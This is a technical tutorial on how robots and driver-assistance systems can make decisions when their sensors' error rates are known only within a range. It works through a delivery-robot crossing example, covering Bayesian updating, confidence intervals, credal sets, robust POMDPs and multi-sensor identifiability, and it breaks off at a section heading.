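# Making decisions when an AI system's own sensors are reliable only within a known range

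## Acting on a sensor whose reliability is known only within a range

Robots, driver-assistance systems and aircraft collision-avoidance systems choose what to do from sensor readings, and every sensor is sometimes wrong. If the designer knows how often a sensor is wrong, probability theory provides a standard way to act on its readings. Often, though, the designer knows only bounds on the error rate. Tests might show, for example, that an obstacle detector misses between 5% and 30% of obstacles, with no reason to favour any number in that range. The best action can then depend on the true miss rate. Statisticians, economists, control engineers and computer scientists have all studied this problem, under different names.

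The *true state* is the fact that the system needs but cannot see directly, such as whether the way ahead is blocked or clear. A *reading* is what the sensor reports. The *sensor model* gives the probability of each reading in each true state. For a detector with only two readings, it consists of two numbers: the *miss rate* (the chance of "clear" when the way is blocked) and the *false-alarm rate* (the chance of "blocked" when the way is clear). *Bayes' rule* revises the probability of each state after a reading. It multiplies the state's earlier probability by the probability of that reading in that state, then divides by the total for all states so that the results add up to one. The *expected loss* of an action is the average of its possible losses, weighted by their probabilities. A *policy* is a rule that maps what the system has observed so far to an action, for instance "cross after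 'clear', wait after 'blocked'". *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data engineers used to train or calibrate a system and the data it receives in use. It can make a previously accurate sensor model inaccurate.

### A robot at a crossing

A delivery robot reaches a crossing that is blocked with probability 0.2. Its detector has a false-alarm rate of 0.1, and the designer knows only that its miss rate, *m*, lies between 0.05 and 0.30. A collision has a loss of 100, waiting has a loss of 5 whether or not the crossing is blocked, and crossing when the way is clear has a loss of 0. Without a detector, the robot should wait, since crossing would have an expected loss of 20.

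Now the detector reports "clear". A robot that took the reading at face value would put the expected loss of crossing at 0. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, warn that a robot which always believes its sensor may at some point make a disastrous decision, and they describe Bayesian updating as the alternative. It is easiest to follow with counts. Out of 1,000 arrivals, 800 find the way clear, and the detector correctly reports "clear" at 720 of them. The other 200 find it blocked. At a miss rate of 0.05 the detector reports "clear" at 10 of those, and at a miss rate of 0.30 it does so at 60. An obstacle is therefore present in 10 of 730 "clear" readings (1.4%) or in 60 of 780 (7.7%). In general:

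$$P(\text{blocked} \mid \text{reading "clear"}) = \frac{0.2\,m}{0.2\,m + 0.8 \times 0.9}$$

Multiplying by the collision cost gives the expected loss of crossing, which the robot has to set against 5 for waiting.

| Reading | Miss rate | Chance of an obstacle | Expected loss of crossing | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "clear" | 0.05 | 1.4% | 1.4 | cross |
| "clear" | 0.30 | 7.7% | 7.7 | wait |
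| "blocked" | 0.05 | 70.4% | 70.4 | wait |
| "blocked" | 0.30 | 63.6% | 63.6 | wait |

So after a "clear" reading, with the same prior probability and costs, crossing is the better action at the low end of the range and waiting is better at the high end. The better action changes at a miss rate of about 0.19, where the chance of an obstacle reaches 5%. After a "blocked" reading, uncertainty about the detector doesn't affect this robot's decision, because the miss rate would have to exceed 0.97 before crossing became the better choice, and the range stops at 0.30.

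Where the miss rate falls within the range also matters only if the penalty for waiting is between 1.4 and 7.7. Below 1.4, the robot should wait after "clear" at every miss rate in the range, and above 7.7 it should always cross. A designer can check this before paying for tests to narrow the range.

The policy "cross after 'clear', wait after 'blocked'" has an average loss of 2.35 per arrival at a miss rate of 0.05 and 7.1 at 0.30. Always waiting has a loss of 5. At a miss rate of 0.30, the top of the range, the robot would do better to ignore its detector and always wait, which is a fairly strong reason to take the range into account.

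### Why not use the midpoint?

A simple shortcut is to pick one number from the range, such as the midpoint of 0.175, and treat it as the true miss rate. A single sensor model used with no allowance for error is called a *nominal model*. Under this one, the chance of an obstacle after a "clear" reading is 4.6%, so crossing has an expected loss of 4.6, slightly less than that of waiting. A uniform distribution over the whole range gives exactly the same figure for a single reading, because the formula uses only the average miss rate.

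Researchers disagree about whether the designer is entitled to assume that even spread. Badings and colleagues give the example of a car whose mass is between 950 and 1,050 kg. They see no logical ground for assigning probabilities to the possible masses without information about which are more likely, though they accept that a designer who has such information can use ordinary Bayesian methods. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) adds the practical concern that a policy with good average performance under an arbitrary prior may behave badly under one of the candidate models. In the robot's case, the average is 4.6, but the actual figure could be 7.7.

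A robot can also be too cautious. If the true miss rate is 0.06, a robot that guards against a rate of 0.30 will wait at crossings it could have taken at little risk. Decision rules such as minimax and minimax regret weigh too much caution against too little in different ways.

### Known noise, noise within a range, and unlisted errors

"Uncertainty" here covers at least three conditions that call for different remedies. *Risk, Ambiguity and Model Misspecification* (Hansen and Marinacci, 2017) distinguishes them for economics. *Risk* is uncertainty within a model, where the probabilities of the outcomes are known. *Ambiguity* is uncertainty across several possible models. *Misspecification* is uncertainty about the models themselves, which may have flaws that nobody has identified.

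Suppose the designer knows that a detector's miss rate is exactly 0.05. The detector will still sometimes fail, and further study won't reveal which readings are wrong. But the system can use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each possible state, then choose the action with the lowest expected loss. When the system acts repeatedly, the standard tool is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, which models a system that moves between hidden states, receives noisy readings and incurs losses that depend on its actions. An ordinary POMDP represents uncertainty about the state but treats its probabilities, including the sensor's error rates, as known.

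**Noise known within a range.** The robot's detector misses obstacles at random, at a rate known only to lie between 0.05 and 0.30. Badings and colleagues describe such cases as a mixture of *aleatoric* uncertainty, meaning randomness that remains however much one learns, and *epistemic* uncertainty, meaning lack of knowledge that more data can reduce. Testing the detector on more obstacles would narrow the range but would not prevent misses. The sensor models that the designer has not ruled out form the *uncertainty set*, which here contains one model for every miss rate in the range. *Robust Policy Synthesis for Uncertain POMDPs via Convex Optimization* (Suilen, Jansen and colleagues, 2020) includes an aviation example in which a system advises pilots on avoiding collisions, and the probability of false observations of other aircraft's speed and altitude is uncertain.

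An old thought experiment shows why a range differs from the single number in its middle. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, presents Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 version. An urn holds 90 balls, 30 red and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that the chance of black is below one third and the second that it is above one third, so no single probability for black fits both. Leonard Savage's axioms, the usual foundation for expected-utility reasoning, rule out this combination of choices. Formenti still considers it defensible, at least when the stakes are high, because in each pair the person picks the bet whose odds are known.

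**Unlisted errors.** An unlisted error is one that nobody allowed for, like a blue ball in the urn. Suppose that one in ten of the obstacles the robot meets is a glass door, that the detector never registers glass, and that no test included any. If the detector misses 30% of the other obstacles, its overall miss rate is 0.37, which is outside the range the designer took to be safe, and the chance of an obstacle after a "clear" reading rises to 9.3%. A detector that freezes and repeats its last reading has a different unlisted error, which a miss rate can't properly describe.

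The usual theory offers little help here because it assumes that the true model is in the set. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) traces that assumption to the statistician Abraham Wald and calls it "often questionable". The paper's criterion also judges an action against models outside the set, giving them less weight the further they lie from it. This protects against errors that resemble the ones already considered. How much it helps with a glass door is less clear, because someone still has to decide which models count as near.

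In engineering, Gansch and Adee (2023) make much the same division in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, a paper on automated driving. They call unlisted errors *ontological* uncertainty. Their example is a camera that classifies objects as cars or pedestrians. They give the next object a 0.6 probability of being a car and a 0.3 probability of being a pedestrian, and reserve the remaining 0.1 for objects missing from the perception model. The reserved 0.1 keeps the gap visible in the safety analysis but doesn't identify the missing objects. For that, Gansch and Adee prescribe studying the environment more thoroughly and extending the perception model, whereas more observation is enough to make an estimated error rate more precise. They concede that the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty is blurred, and suggest surprise at new behaviour as a rough guide.

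*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure that, after each test of an AI system, puts an upper bound on the chance that the next run will show a new kind of failure. It adapts a method for estimating the chance that the next animal in a survey belongs to an unseen species. The bound remains valid even if the developer checks it after every test and stops as soon as it looks low enough. The procedure requires test cases that represent the conditions of use, or a known correction for the difference, and a consistent way to decide whether a failure is new. The paper reports results only for records of coding agents, so the procedure's usefulness for physical sensors has not yet been shown. A low chance of a new failure also doesn't mean that the failure would do little harm.

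### What makes a sensor's reliability uncertain

Calibration drifts, lenses scratch, and electronic parts age. In a city street, satellite signals reflect off buildings before they reach a receiver, so the position error depends on the street. Some uncertainty ranges narrow with use. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle that measures its speed through its wheels. Uncertainty about the wheel diameters is large just after the vehicle starts, and further measurements reduce it.

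Weather is harder because a system can pass from good conditions to bad ones within seconds. In October 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into FSD, Tesla's camera-based driving system. FSD is supposed to recognise when poor visibility has degraded its performance and warn the driver, and the investigators are asking whether it fails to do so. Their summary of the preliminary stage lists nine incidents, one of them fatal. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* names sun glare, fog and dust among the conditions and, citing the news site Electrek, puts the number of vehicles at 3,203,754. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, says the agency has upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. The letter still refers to a "potential failure", so the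 inquiry is open and NHTSA has not found a defect.

A single reliability range that covers both clear air and fog will be wide. A system that can recognise fog may use a narrower range for each condition, but then its safety depends on recognising the fog.

Some changes in use leave the sensor model unchanged. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) distinguishes *control-based shift*, in which a new policy takes the system into different states, from *deployment shift*, in which the probabilities of the readings in a given state change, as when fog changes the miss rate. If a new route takes the robot through busier corridors, where 40% of crossings are blocked, the detector may work exactly as before, but the miss rate above which waiting is the better choice after a "clear" reading falls from 0.19 to about 0.07.

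A scratched lens may produce a *fixed error*, an unknown rate that stays the same from one reading to the next, while drifting fog produces a *varying error*, a rate that may change at every reading. The distinction matters only over many readings, because a robot can gradually learn a fixed rate from experience but can learn much less about one that keeps changing.

The designer must first set the range, since any mistake in it affects every later calculation. The robot then needs a way to revise its beliefs when the sensor model is a range, and a rule for choosing when the best action differs between the two ends of that range. Most systems take many readings and many actions, so planning over time comes next, followed by tracking quantities that change and combining several sensors whose errors may share a cause. Learned components raise further problems, because a perception network's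 error rates may change with the scene and a learned policy may respond badly to false readings. The last steps are to test how well the finished policy handles sensor error and to monitor whether the true miss rate has left its range.

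## Setting the range of possible sensor behaviour

To set the range for the robot's detector, engineers first test it. Suppose they put an obstacle in its path 100 times and the detector reports "clear" 12 times. The observed miss rate is 12%, but a detector with a true miss rate of 8% or 17% could easily produce the same count. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a range called a *confidence interval*. If the engineers repeated the whole test many times and calculated a 95% confidence interval each time, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

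For error rates, a common choice is the Clopper–Pearson interval, also known as the exact interval. With *k* misses in *n* trials, its limits are the miss rates at which a count as extreme as *k* would have a probability of only 2.5%:

$$P(\text{at most } k \text{ misses} \mid m_{\text{upper}}) = 0.025, \qquad P(\text{at least } k \text{ misses} \mid m_{\text{lower}}) = 0.025$$

For 12 misses in 100 trials, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the miss rate runs from 6.4% to 20.0%. Scarbro and Mangal use this interval to model the errors of learned perception. They prefer it to the narrower Wilson interval, which can contain the true rate less often than its stated confidence level in small samples, especially when the rate is close to 0 or 1. The wider range makes the system more cautious.

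The interval includes 19%, the miss rate at which the robot's better action after "clear" changes, so this test isn't quite enough to settle the decision. If the engineers had seen 120 misses in 1,000 trials, the interval would run from about 10% to 14%, and crossing would be better at every miss rate in that range.

A sensor that misses nothing in a test may still have a positive miss rate. If the miss rate is *m*, the chance of *n* detections in a row is (1 − *m*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *m* is about 3/*n*. After 100 trials without a miss, the engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3%. (The two-sided 95% interval allows only 2.5% on this side, so its upper limit is about 3.7/*n*.) To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, they would need 299 trials without a miss.

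Each additional error rate brings another chance of a wrong interval. Scarbro and Mangal keep the sum of these chances within the total they are willing to accept. If the designer wants 95% confidence in the miss rate and the false-alarm rate together, each can have a 97.5% interval, and the one for the miss rate widens to 5.8–21.2%. A sensor with dozens of states and readings needs much wider intervals or much more data. Adding the chances is also conservative, because it allows for the worst possible relation between the errors.

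All these figures assume that the trials are independent and share one miss rate. The engineers may learn much less from ten trials with each of ten obstacles than from one trial with each of 100 obstacles.

### Widening the range for untested conditions

The test gave a range of 6.4–20.0%. Suppose all 100 trials took place in dry weather and good light, with ordinary boxes and barriers. The range then accounts for chance variation only under those conditions, but the robot will also work in rain and at dusk. Its designer therefore rounds the lower limit down to 5% and raises the upper limit to 30%.

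This widening is a judgement. No calculation from the 100 trials yields 30%, and the original interval's 95% confidence doesn't carry over to the new one. The designer can at least state the assumption behind it. If up to one obstacle in eight is of an untested kind that the detector might always miss, the upper limit becomes 0.875 × 20.0% + 12.5% = 30%. A reviewer can then dispute the one-in-eight figure or ask for tests on wet surfaces and glass. Researchers have tried both too narrow and too wide a range in a satellite-navigation experiment.

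Testing the missing conditions, when the designer can, is usually better than guessing. The list of conditions may be very long for a neural network, and neural networks need their own bounds.

### When nobody knows the true state

The test worked because the engineers knew that every crossing was blocked. In use, the robot collects far more readings, but usually nobody records what was really there. A lone detector then reveals only how often it reports "blocked":

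$$P(\text{"blocked"}) = \pi(1-m) + (1-\pi)f$$

Here π is the share of crossings that are blocked, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. This is one equation in three unknowns. Suppose the detector reports "blocked" at 25% of crossings. That fits both π = 0.20, *m* = 0.15, *f* = 0.10 and π = 0.25, *m* = 0.30, *f* = 0.10. Another million readings would make the 25% more precise but would not show which set of values is right, so statisticians say that the rates are not *identifiable*.

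More sensors can help, because the pattern of agreement between them gives information about their error rates. Methods for using this information came largely from medicine, where doctors often have several imperfect tests for a disease and no perfect one. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating the error rates of several observers when the right answers are unknown. A year later, Hui and Walter covered the case of two tests used in two populations. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) applies Hui and Walter's approach to software classifiers that process a stream of unlabelled data.

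| Set-up | Unknown rates | Independent proportions in the data |
|---|---|---|
| One detector, one place | 3 | 1 |
| Two detectors, one place | 5 | 3 |
| Two detectors, two places | 6 | 6 |
| Three detectors, one place | 7 | 7 |

Enough equations don't guarantee a unique solution, but three detectors in one place do have one under suitable assumptions. The case is easiest to follow when all three have the same error rates. The chance that a chosen group of *k* detectors all report "blocked" is then

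$$\pi(1-m)^k + (1-\pi)f^k, \qquad k = 1, 2, 3$$

Suppose these chances, estimated from the robot's records, are 25%, 15.25% and 12.36%. The only solution in which the detectors do better than chance is π = 0.20, *m* = 0.15 and *f* = 0.10. The rival explanation, with a miss rate of 0.30, would make two detectors agree on "blocked" at only 13% of crossings. If the three detectors have different error rates, the same reasoning applies with seven equations, and *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) gives the formula.

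*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* gives the conditions for the version with two tests and two populations. The disease must be more common in one population than in the other, each test must have the same error rates in both, and the tests must be *conditionally independent*, meaning that once the true state is known, one test's result gives no information about the other's. The three-sensor version needs only one population but still requires conditional independence. The detectors must also be better than chance, because the data would look the same if "blocked" and "clear" were swapped and every error became a correct report.

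Sometimes the data show that an assumption is doubtful. In *Sensitivity and specificity of human point-of-care circulating cathodic antigen (POC-CCA) test*, a study of a schistosomiasis test in African livestock, the researchers planned to treat slaughtered and live animals as two populations. The disease turned out to be about equally common in both, so they merged the two groups and relied partly on earlier knowledge of the tests' accuracy. A robot operator comparing two routes with the same share of blocked crossings has the same difficulty, because the second route only repeats the equations from the first.

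Dependence is harder to spot. Suppose again that one obstacle in ten is a glass door, and that all three detectors respond to it as they would to a clear crossing. They still miss 15% of other obstacles, so the true miss rate is 22.5%. But the data are the same as if the glass doors were not there, so the calculation gives a miss rate of 15%. This is below the 19% at which the robot should start waiting, and more readings from the same three detectors would never reveal the mistake.

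Shared causes of error are common. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* used four tests on sheep and goats. Two of the tests measured the same biological process, so the researchers did not treat them as independent and added terms to their model for errors that occur together. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) reports preliminary evidence that independence can't be assumed for neural perception networks, even when they use different sources of data. Its experiments did not cover physically different sensors such as cameras and radar.

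A designer who doubts that sensors fail independently can use a range of accuracy figures instead of a single estimate. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) calculates all the accuracy figures for a new test that are consistent with the data and the reference test's error rates. An extra assumption can narrow the range, for instance that the new test is more likely to be wrong than right when the reference test is wrong. Using a range seems safer for robots too, unless the designer has a physical reason to think that the sensors fail independently.

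### Ways of writing the set

For a detector with two readings, the designer may need only one interval for the miss rate and one for the false-alarm rate. Sensors with more possible readings need a fuller description. If the detector can also report "unsure", for example, its behaviour at a blocked crossing is a probability distribution *p* over three readings, and the designer has to specify which distributions are possible.

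A *credal set* is a set of probability distributions that together represent one state of belief. An event's *lower* and *upper probability* are the smallest and largest probabilities that distributions in the set give it. Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025), in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, describe these as pessimistic and optimistic assessments of the event. The *lower* and *upper expectation* are the smallest and largest values that the distributions give for an average, such as the expected loss.

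**Probability intervals** give each reading *x* its own lower limit *l* and upper limit *u*:

$$\{p : l(x) \le p(x) \le u(x) \text{ for every } x,\ \textstyle\sum_x p(x) = 1\}$$

At a blocked crossing, the designer might set the probability of a "clear" reading at 5–30%, "unsure" at 5–15% and "blocked" at 60–95%. "Blocked" can't reach 95%, because the other two readings take up at least 10% between them, so the designer should lower its upper limit to 90%. *Credal Valuation Networks for Machine Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (Ristic, Benavoli and Arulampalam, 2022) gives the general conditions: the lower limits must add up to at most 100%, the upper limits must add up to at least 100%, and some distribution in the set must reach each limit. Intervals take little storage, with two numbers per reading instead of one. They usually can't express a relation between readings, such as "the detector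 returns 'unsure' at least as often as 'clear'".

**General credal sets** can. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2022), in *Multi-Target Decision Making under Conditions of Severe Uncertainty*, define them through limits on the expected values of chosen functions:

$$\{p : \underline{b}_j \le \mathbb{E}_p(f_j) \le \overline{b}_j,\ j = 1, \dots, r\}$$

To add the relation that "unsure" is at least as likely as "clear", the designer takes a function that equals 1 for "unsure", −1 for "clear" and 0 for "blocked", and requires its expected value to be at least zero. Since "unsure" has a probability of at most 15%, the upper limit for "clear" falls from 30% to 15%. With a finite number of readings, the set of probability distributions that meet these constraints has a finite number of corners, and the worst expected loss always occurs at one of them.

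These sets are *convex*, which means they contain every mixture of their members. A designer may know that a detector is either intact, with a miss rate of 5%, or damaged, with a rate of 30%. A convex set that contains both rates must also contain 17.5%, so the designer can't use one to rule out the values in between.

**The contamination model**, from robust statistics, starts with a nominal distribution *P* and allows for some unexplained behaviour:

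$$\{(1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon Q : Q \text{ is any distribution}\}$$

With a nominal miss rate of 5% and ε = 0.1, the detector follows the nominal model 90% of the time and may do anything in the remaining 10%. Its overall miss rate can therefore range from 4.5% (0.9 × 5%), if it never misses in that remainder, to 14.5%, if it always does. The assumption about one untested obstacle in eight has the same form, with ε = 0.125. Applying it to the whole test interval of 6.4–20.0% gives 5.6–30.0%, close to the designer's 5–30%.

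The model suits occasional faults of an unknown kind. It excludes detectors much better than the nominal one, since every detector in the set misses at least 4.5% of obstacles. It covers a general decline in performance only if the decline is small enough to count as contamination.

**Bounds on a cumulative distribution** suit sensors that return a number. The cumulative distribution *F*(*x*) is the probability of a value no greater than *x*, and the designer places it between two curves:

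$$\underline{F}(x) \le F(x) \le \overline{F}(x) \quad \text{for every } x$$

Engineers often call the result a probability box. Suppose that between 80% and 95% of a rangefinder's errors are no larger than 10 cm, at least 95% are no larger than 30 cm, and none exceeds 2 m. The average error could then be anywhere from 0.5 cm to 22.5 cm. Much of the upper figure comes from the largest 5% of errors, and without the 2 m limit the average would have no upper bound. The curves don't specify how errors are distributed between them. For example, the errors between 10 and 30 cm could be spread evenly across that range or all be exactly 30 cm.

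**Distance balls** contain every distribution within a radius *r* of the nominal distribution *P*₀, {*P* : *D*(*P*, *P*₀) ≤ *r*}. Which distributions they include depends heavily on the distance measure *D*.

*Total variation* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event:

$$TV(P, P_0) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x \lvert p(x) - p_0(x) \rvert$$

Around a nominal miss rate of 5%, a total variation radius of 0.1 allows any miss rate from 0 to 15%. The ball includes every model from the contamination example, and also the better detectors that example excluded. Total variation does not depend on how far apart two readings are. If a noiseless rangefinder starts to read 5 cm too long, its total variation distance from the nominal model is 1, the largest possible value, and an error of 5 m would give the same distance.

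*Kullback–Leibler divergence* compares probabilities by their ratio:

$$KL(P \parallel P_0) = \sum_x p(x) \ln \frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

Around the same 5%, a radius of 0.02 gives a range of about 1.3% to 9.9%. The divergence is infinite whenever *P* allows a reading to which the nominal model gives zero probability. If a detector never returned an error code during testing and the designer gives that code a probability of zero, no finite radius will include a distribution in which the code can occur. This is a serious gap if the worry is new kinds of failure.

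*Wasserstein distance* is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move readings to turn one distribution into the other:

$$W(P, P_0) = \min \mathbb{E}\lvert X - Y \rvert$$

The minimum is over all ways of pairing a reading *X* from *P* with a reading *Y* from *P*₀. The rangefinder that reads 5 cm too long is now 5 cm from its nominal model, which most people would consider a small error. But a radius of 5 cm also admits a sensor that is wrong by 5 m once in a hundred readings, and those rare errors may matter much more for a robot's decisions. The measure also needs a sensible distance between readings, which exists for readings in metres but not for labels such as "unsure" and "clear".

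Chau and colleagues place total variation and Wasserstein distance in one family. Each is the largest difference between a function's expected values under two distributions, for any function in a chosen class. A radius therefore limits how much the expected value of any function in that class can change. Losses in the robot's case run from 0 to 100, so a change of 0.1 in total variation can change a policy's expected loss by at most 10. The designer still has to choose the radius, and test data only partly determine it, for the same reason that they did not determine the 30%.

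Belief functions, which assign weight to groups of states as well as to single ones, are a further option, used mainly for combining sensors.

### Fixed or varying, separate or joint

A range of 5% to 30% for a sensor's miss rate does not specify whether the rate is fixed or can vary within that range. Suppose the robot meets two obstacles in turn. If the miss rate *m* is fixed, the chance of missing the first obstacle and detecting the second is *m*(1 − *m*), which lies between 4.75% and 21%. If the rate can change between obstacles, the limits widen to 3.5% and 28.5%, because the first obstacle can have the highest miss rate and the second the lowest, or the reverse.

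*Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) also describes cases in between, using the example of a delivery drone. The drone's chance of being detected may vary while a city tries out positions for the monitors that enforce its no-fly zones, then become fixed once the monitors are in place.

Earlier work showed that fixed and varying uncertainty give the same worst-case value when a system can see the true state and its uncertainty is bounded separately for each state and action. Bovy and colleagues prove that this no longer holds when the state is hidden. In their counterexample, the best guaranteed reward is 66⅔ with fixed probabilities and 65½ with varying ones. The gap is small, but it shows that a designer can't switch freely between the two assumptions. The values can differ because a system that can't see the state bases its actions on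 past observations, and in the worst case, varying probabilities can change with that history in ways that lower the reward.

Scarbro and Mangal choose varying error for their safety checks. It allows every belief possible under fixed error, so a guarantee that holds under varying error also holds under fixed error. It also takes less computation, because the system can update a compact summary instead of reprocessing its whole history.

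The choice also affects how to read the original test. If 1 of the 12 misses came in 50 trials in clear air and the other 11 in 50 trials in mist, the observed miss rates were 2% and 22%, both outside the interval of 6.4–20.0%. When the error rate varies, an interval from pooled data estimates the average over the test conditions, which may differ from the rate at any particular moment.

The remaining choice is whether to bound the error rates in different states jointly or separately. Many detectors have an alarm threshold, and lowering it reduces misses but causes more false alarms. Suppose the robot's detector may have a miss rate of 5% with a false-alarm rate of 20%, a miss rate of 30% with a false-alarm rate of 5%, or any pair of rates on the straight line between them. *Joint* bounds allow only these pairs, while *separate* bounds allow any miss rate from 5% to 30% with any false-alarm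 rate from 5% to 20%, including high rates of both errors. If the robot crosses after "clear" and waits after "blocked", its average loss per arrival lies between 2.75 and 6.9 with joint bounds and between 2.15 and 7.5 with separate ones.

Specialists call separate bounds *rectangular*. Bovy and colleagues note that most definitions of robust decision processes assume some form of rectangular bounds. These bounds are safe in that they never exclude a combination the joint bounds allow, but the system may guard against a sensor that couldn't exist.

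### Learning ranges while a robot works

The range a designer first sets can be revised later. *Bayesian learning for the robust verification of autonomous robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that revises the ranges for event rates during a mission and uses them to check the robot's plans. The method treats events that recur, such as a failed cleaning attempt, differently from events that happen at most once, such as catastrophic damage.

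For recurring events, the designer starts with an expected rate λ₀ and a weight *t*₀, which states how many hours of observation that expectation is worth. After *n* events in *t* hours, the new estimate is

$$\lambda = \frac{t_0\lambda_0 + n}{t_0 + t}$$

The designer supplies ranges for the expected event rate, λ₀, and the weight given to it, *t*₀, and the method computes the lowest and highest rate estimates those ranges allow. Suppose λ₀ is 0.02–0.06 events per hour and *t*₀ is 50–100 hours. If the robot records 12 events in 300 hours, the range for the rate narrows to 0.035–0.045 events per hour.

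The resulting range is not a confidence interval, and it can exclude the true rate if the starting range is poor. For example, 30 events in the same 300 hours give an observed rate of 0.10, but the formula gives a range of 0.080–0.094, which excludes the true rate if that rate is 0.10. In simulations, Zhao and colleagues found that recovery from a wrong starting range depended heavily on its weight, with more heavily weighted ranges needing more observations to correct. For rates that change over time, they suggest using a separate method to detect the change and reset the estimate.

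For an event that has not yet occurred, the designer states only partial beliefs, such as a 50% chance that the rate is below one in 5,000 hours. The upper limit on the rate falls as the robot works without incident, but in the simplified formula for this case it levels off at the stated rate divided by the stated chance, here one in 2,500 hours. The 3/*n* limit would keep falling, but it is valid only for independent trials at a constant rate.

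The team tested the method on a simulated underwater robot that inspects six mooring chains at a floating wind farm and cleans them where necessary. Before each cleaning attempt, the robot compared plans for the remaining chains. It considered only plans that kept the probability of catastrophic failure at or below 5% and stayed within the remaining energy, and from these it chose one that cleaned the most chains. At the third chain, all eight plans met both limits before the first attempt. That attempt failed, using energy and raising the estimated failure rate, and seven plans then met the limits. After a second failure, only five plans met them, and the third attempt succeeded. Over ten runs, almost all the computing time went into checking the plans, and learning the ranges took very little. The number of plans grows exponentially with the number of chains, so checking them could take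 much longer on larger missions.

Zhao and colleagues assume that the robot can observe its true state, and they learn the rates of events such as failed cleaning. They suggest combining their estimators with models in which the state is hidden, but say that the necessary checking techniques for continuous time don't yet exist. To learn its detector's miss rate in the same way, a robot would first have to find out which crossings were really blocked. If it waits after every "blocked" reading and crosses after every "clear" one, it learns about its misses mainly by hitting things. Someone would therefore have to arrange a safer check, such as a second look from a person or a sensor that fails for different reasons.

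## Updating beliefs when the sensor model is a range

After a "clear" reading, the robot's chance of facing an obstacle was 1.4% at one end of the miss-rate range and 7.7% at the other. Those two figures already follow the standard method for ranges, the *generalised Bayes rule*, which the statistician Peter Walley set out in a 1991 book. The system applies Bayes' rule under every distribution in its credal set, then reports the lowest and highest results. For an event *A* and a reading *x*, Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, write it as

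$$\underline{P}(A \mid x) = \inf_{P \in \mathcal{M}} \frac{P(A \cap x)}{P(x)}, \qquad \overline{P}(A \mid x) = \sup_{P \in \mathcal{M}} \frac{P(A \cap x)}{P(x)}$$

where 𝓜 is the credal set, and inf and sup are the lowest and highest values over it. The fraction has no meaning under a distribution that gives the reading zero probability. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) drops such distributions from the set.

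Statisticians often have a precise model of the data and a range for the prior, as in lecture notes from NC State (2022). The robot instead has a precise prior and a range for the sensor. The rule works with either range, or with both at once. If the share of blocked crossings is also uncertain, between 10% and 30%, the chance of an obstacle after "clear" is between 0.6% and 12.5%.

Odds make longer calculations easier. The odds of an obstacle are the chance that the way is blocked divided by the chance that it is clear, so the robot starts at 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Each reading multiplies the odds by a factor:

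$$\text{"clear"}: \ \frac{m}{0.9} \qquad\qquad \text{"blocked"}: \ \frac{1-m}{0.1}$$

As the miss rate *m* increases, the first factor steadily rises and the second steadily falls. The lowest and highest chances of an obstacle after one reading are therefore at the two ends of the range, so the system needs to check only those.

### Several readings of the same crossing

Suppose the robot stays where it is and takes a second reading. The result depends on how the two errors are related.

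| Readings | Errors | Chance of an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| "clear", "clear" | independent | 0.08–2.7% |
| "clear", "clear" | second reading repeats the first | 1.4–7.7% |
| one "clear", one "blocked" | independent, fixed miss rate | 11.7–36.8% |
| one "clear", one "blocked" | independent, varying miss rate | 8.9–44.2% |

"Independent" here means conditionally independent, given the true state and the error rates. After two independent "clear" readings, even the highest figure, 2.7%, is below the 5% at which waiting becomes the better action. So the robot can cross, and its designer doesn't need to test the detector further for this case.

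If the second reading only copies the first, it adds no information. This could happen if the detector processed the same camera frame twice, or if a pole hides the obstacle from where the robot is standing. A designer who can't tell whether the errors are independent or copied has to allow for anything from 0.08% to 7.7%, so the second reading doesn't settle the decision.

A second "clear" reading can make an obstacle slightly more likely. Suppose that misses always repeat but false alarms are independent. A clear crossing then produces one "clear" reading 90% of the time and two in a row 81% of the time, but a detector that misses an obstacle once will miss it again. At a miss rate of 0.30, the second reading raises the chance of an obstacle from 7.7% to 8.5%. Moving the robot a metre before the second reading may be more useful than taking ten readings from the same spot.

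The last two rows of the table differ only in whether the miss rate can change between readings. If it is fixed, the two factors contain the same *m*, and the odds depend on *m*(1 − *m*). If it can vary, the highest figure comes from a miss rate of 0.30 for the "clear" reading and 0.05 for the "blocked" one, and the lowest comes from the reverse. Both ranges are entirely above 5%, so the robot should wait in either case.

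A system can end up with the wider range by accident if it stores only the lowest and highest chances after each reading and starts from them at the next. After "clear", it stores 1.4% and 7.7%. When "blocked" arrives, it updates the lower figure with the highest miss rate and the higher figure with the lowest miss rate, which gives 8.9% and 44.2%. Because it didn't store which miss rate produced each figure, its calculation allows the rate to change between readings.

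### When the ends of the range are not enough

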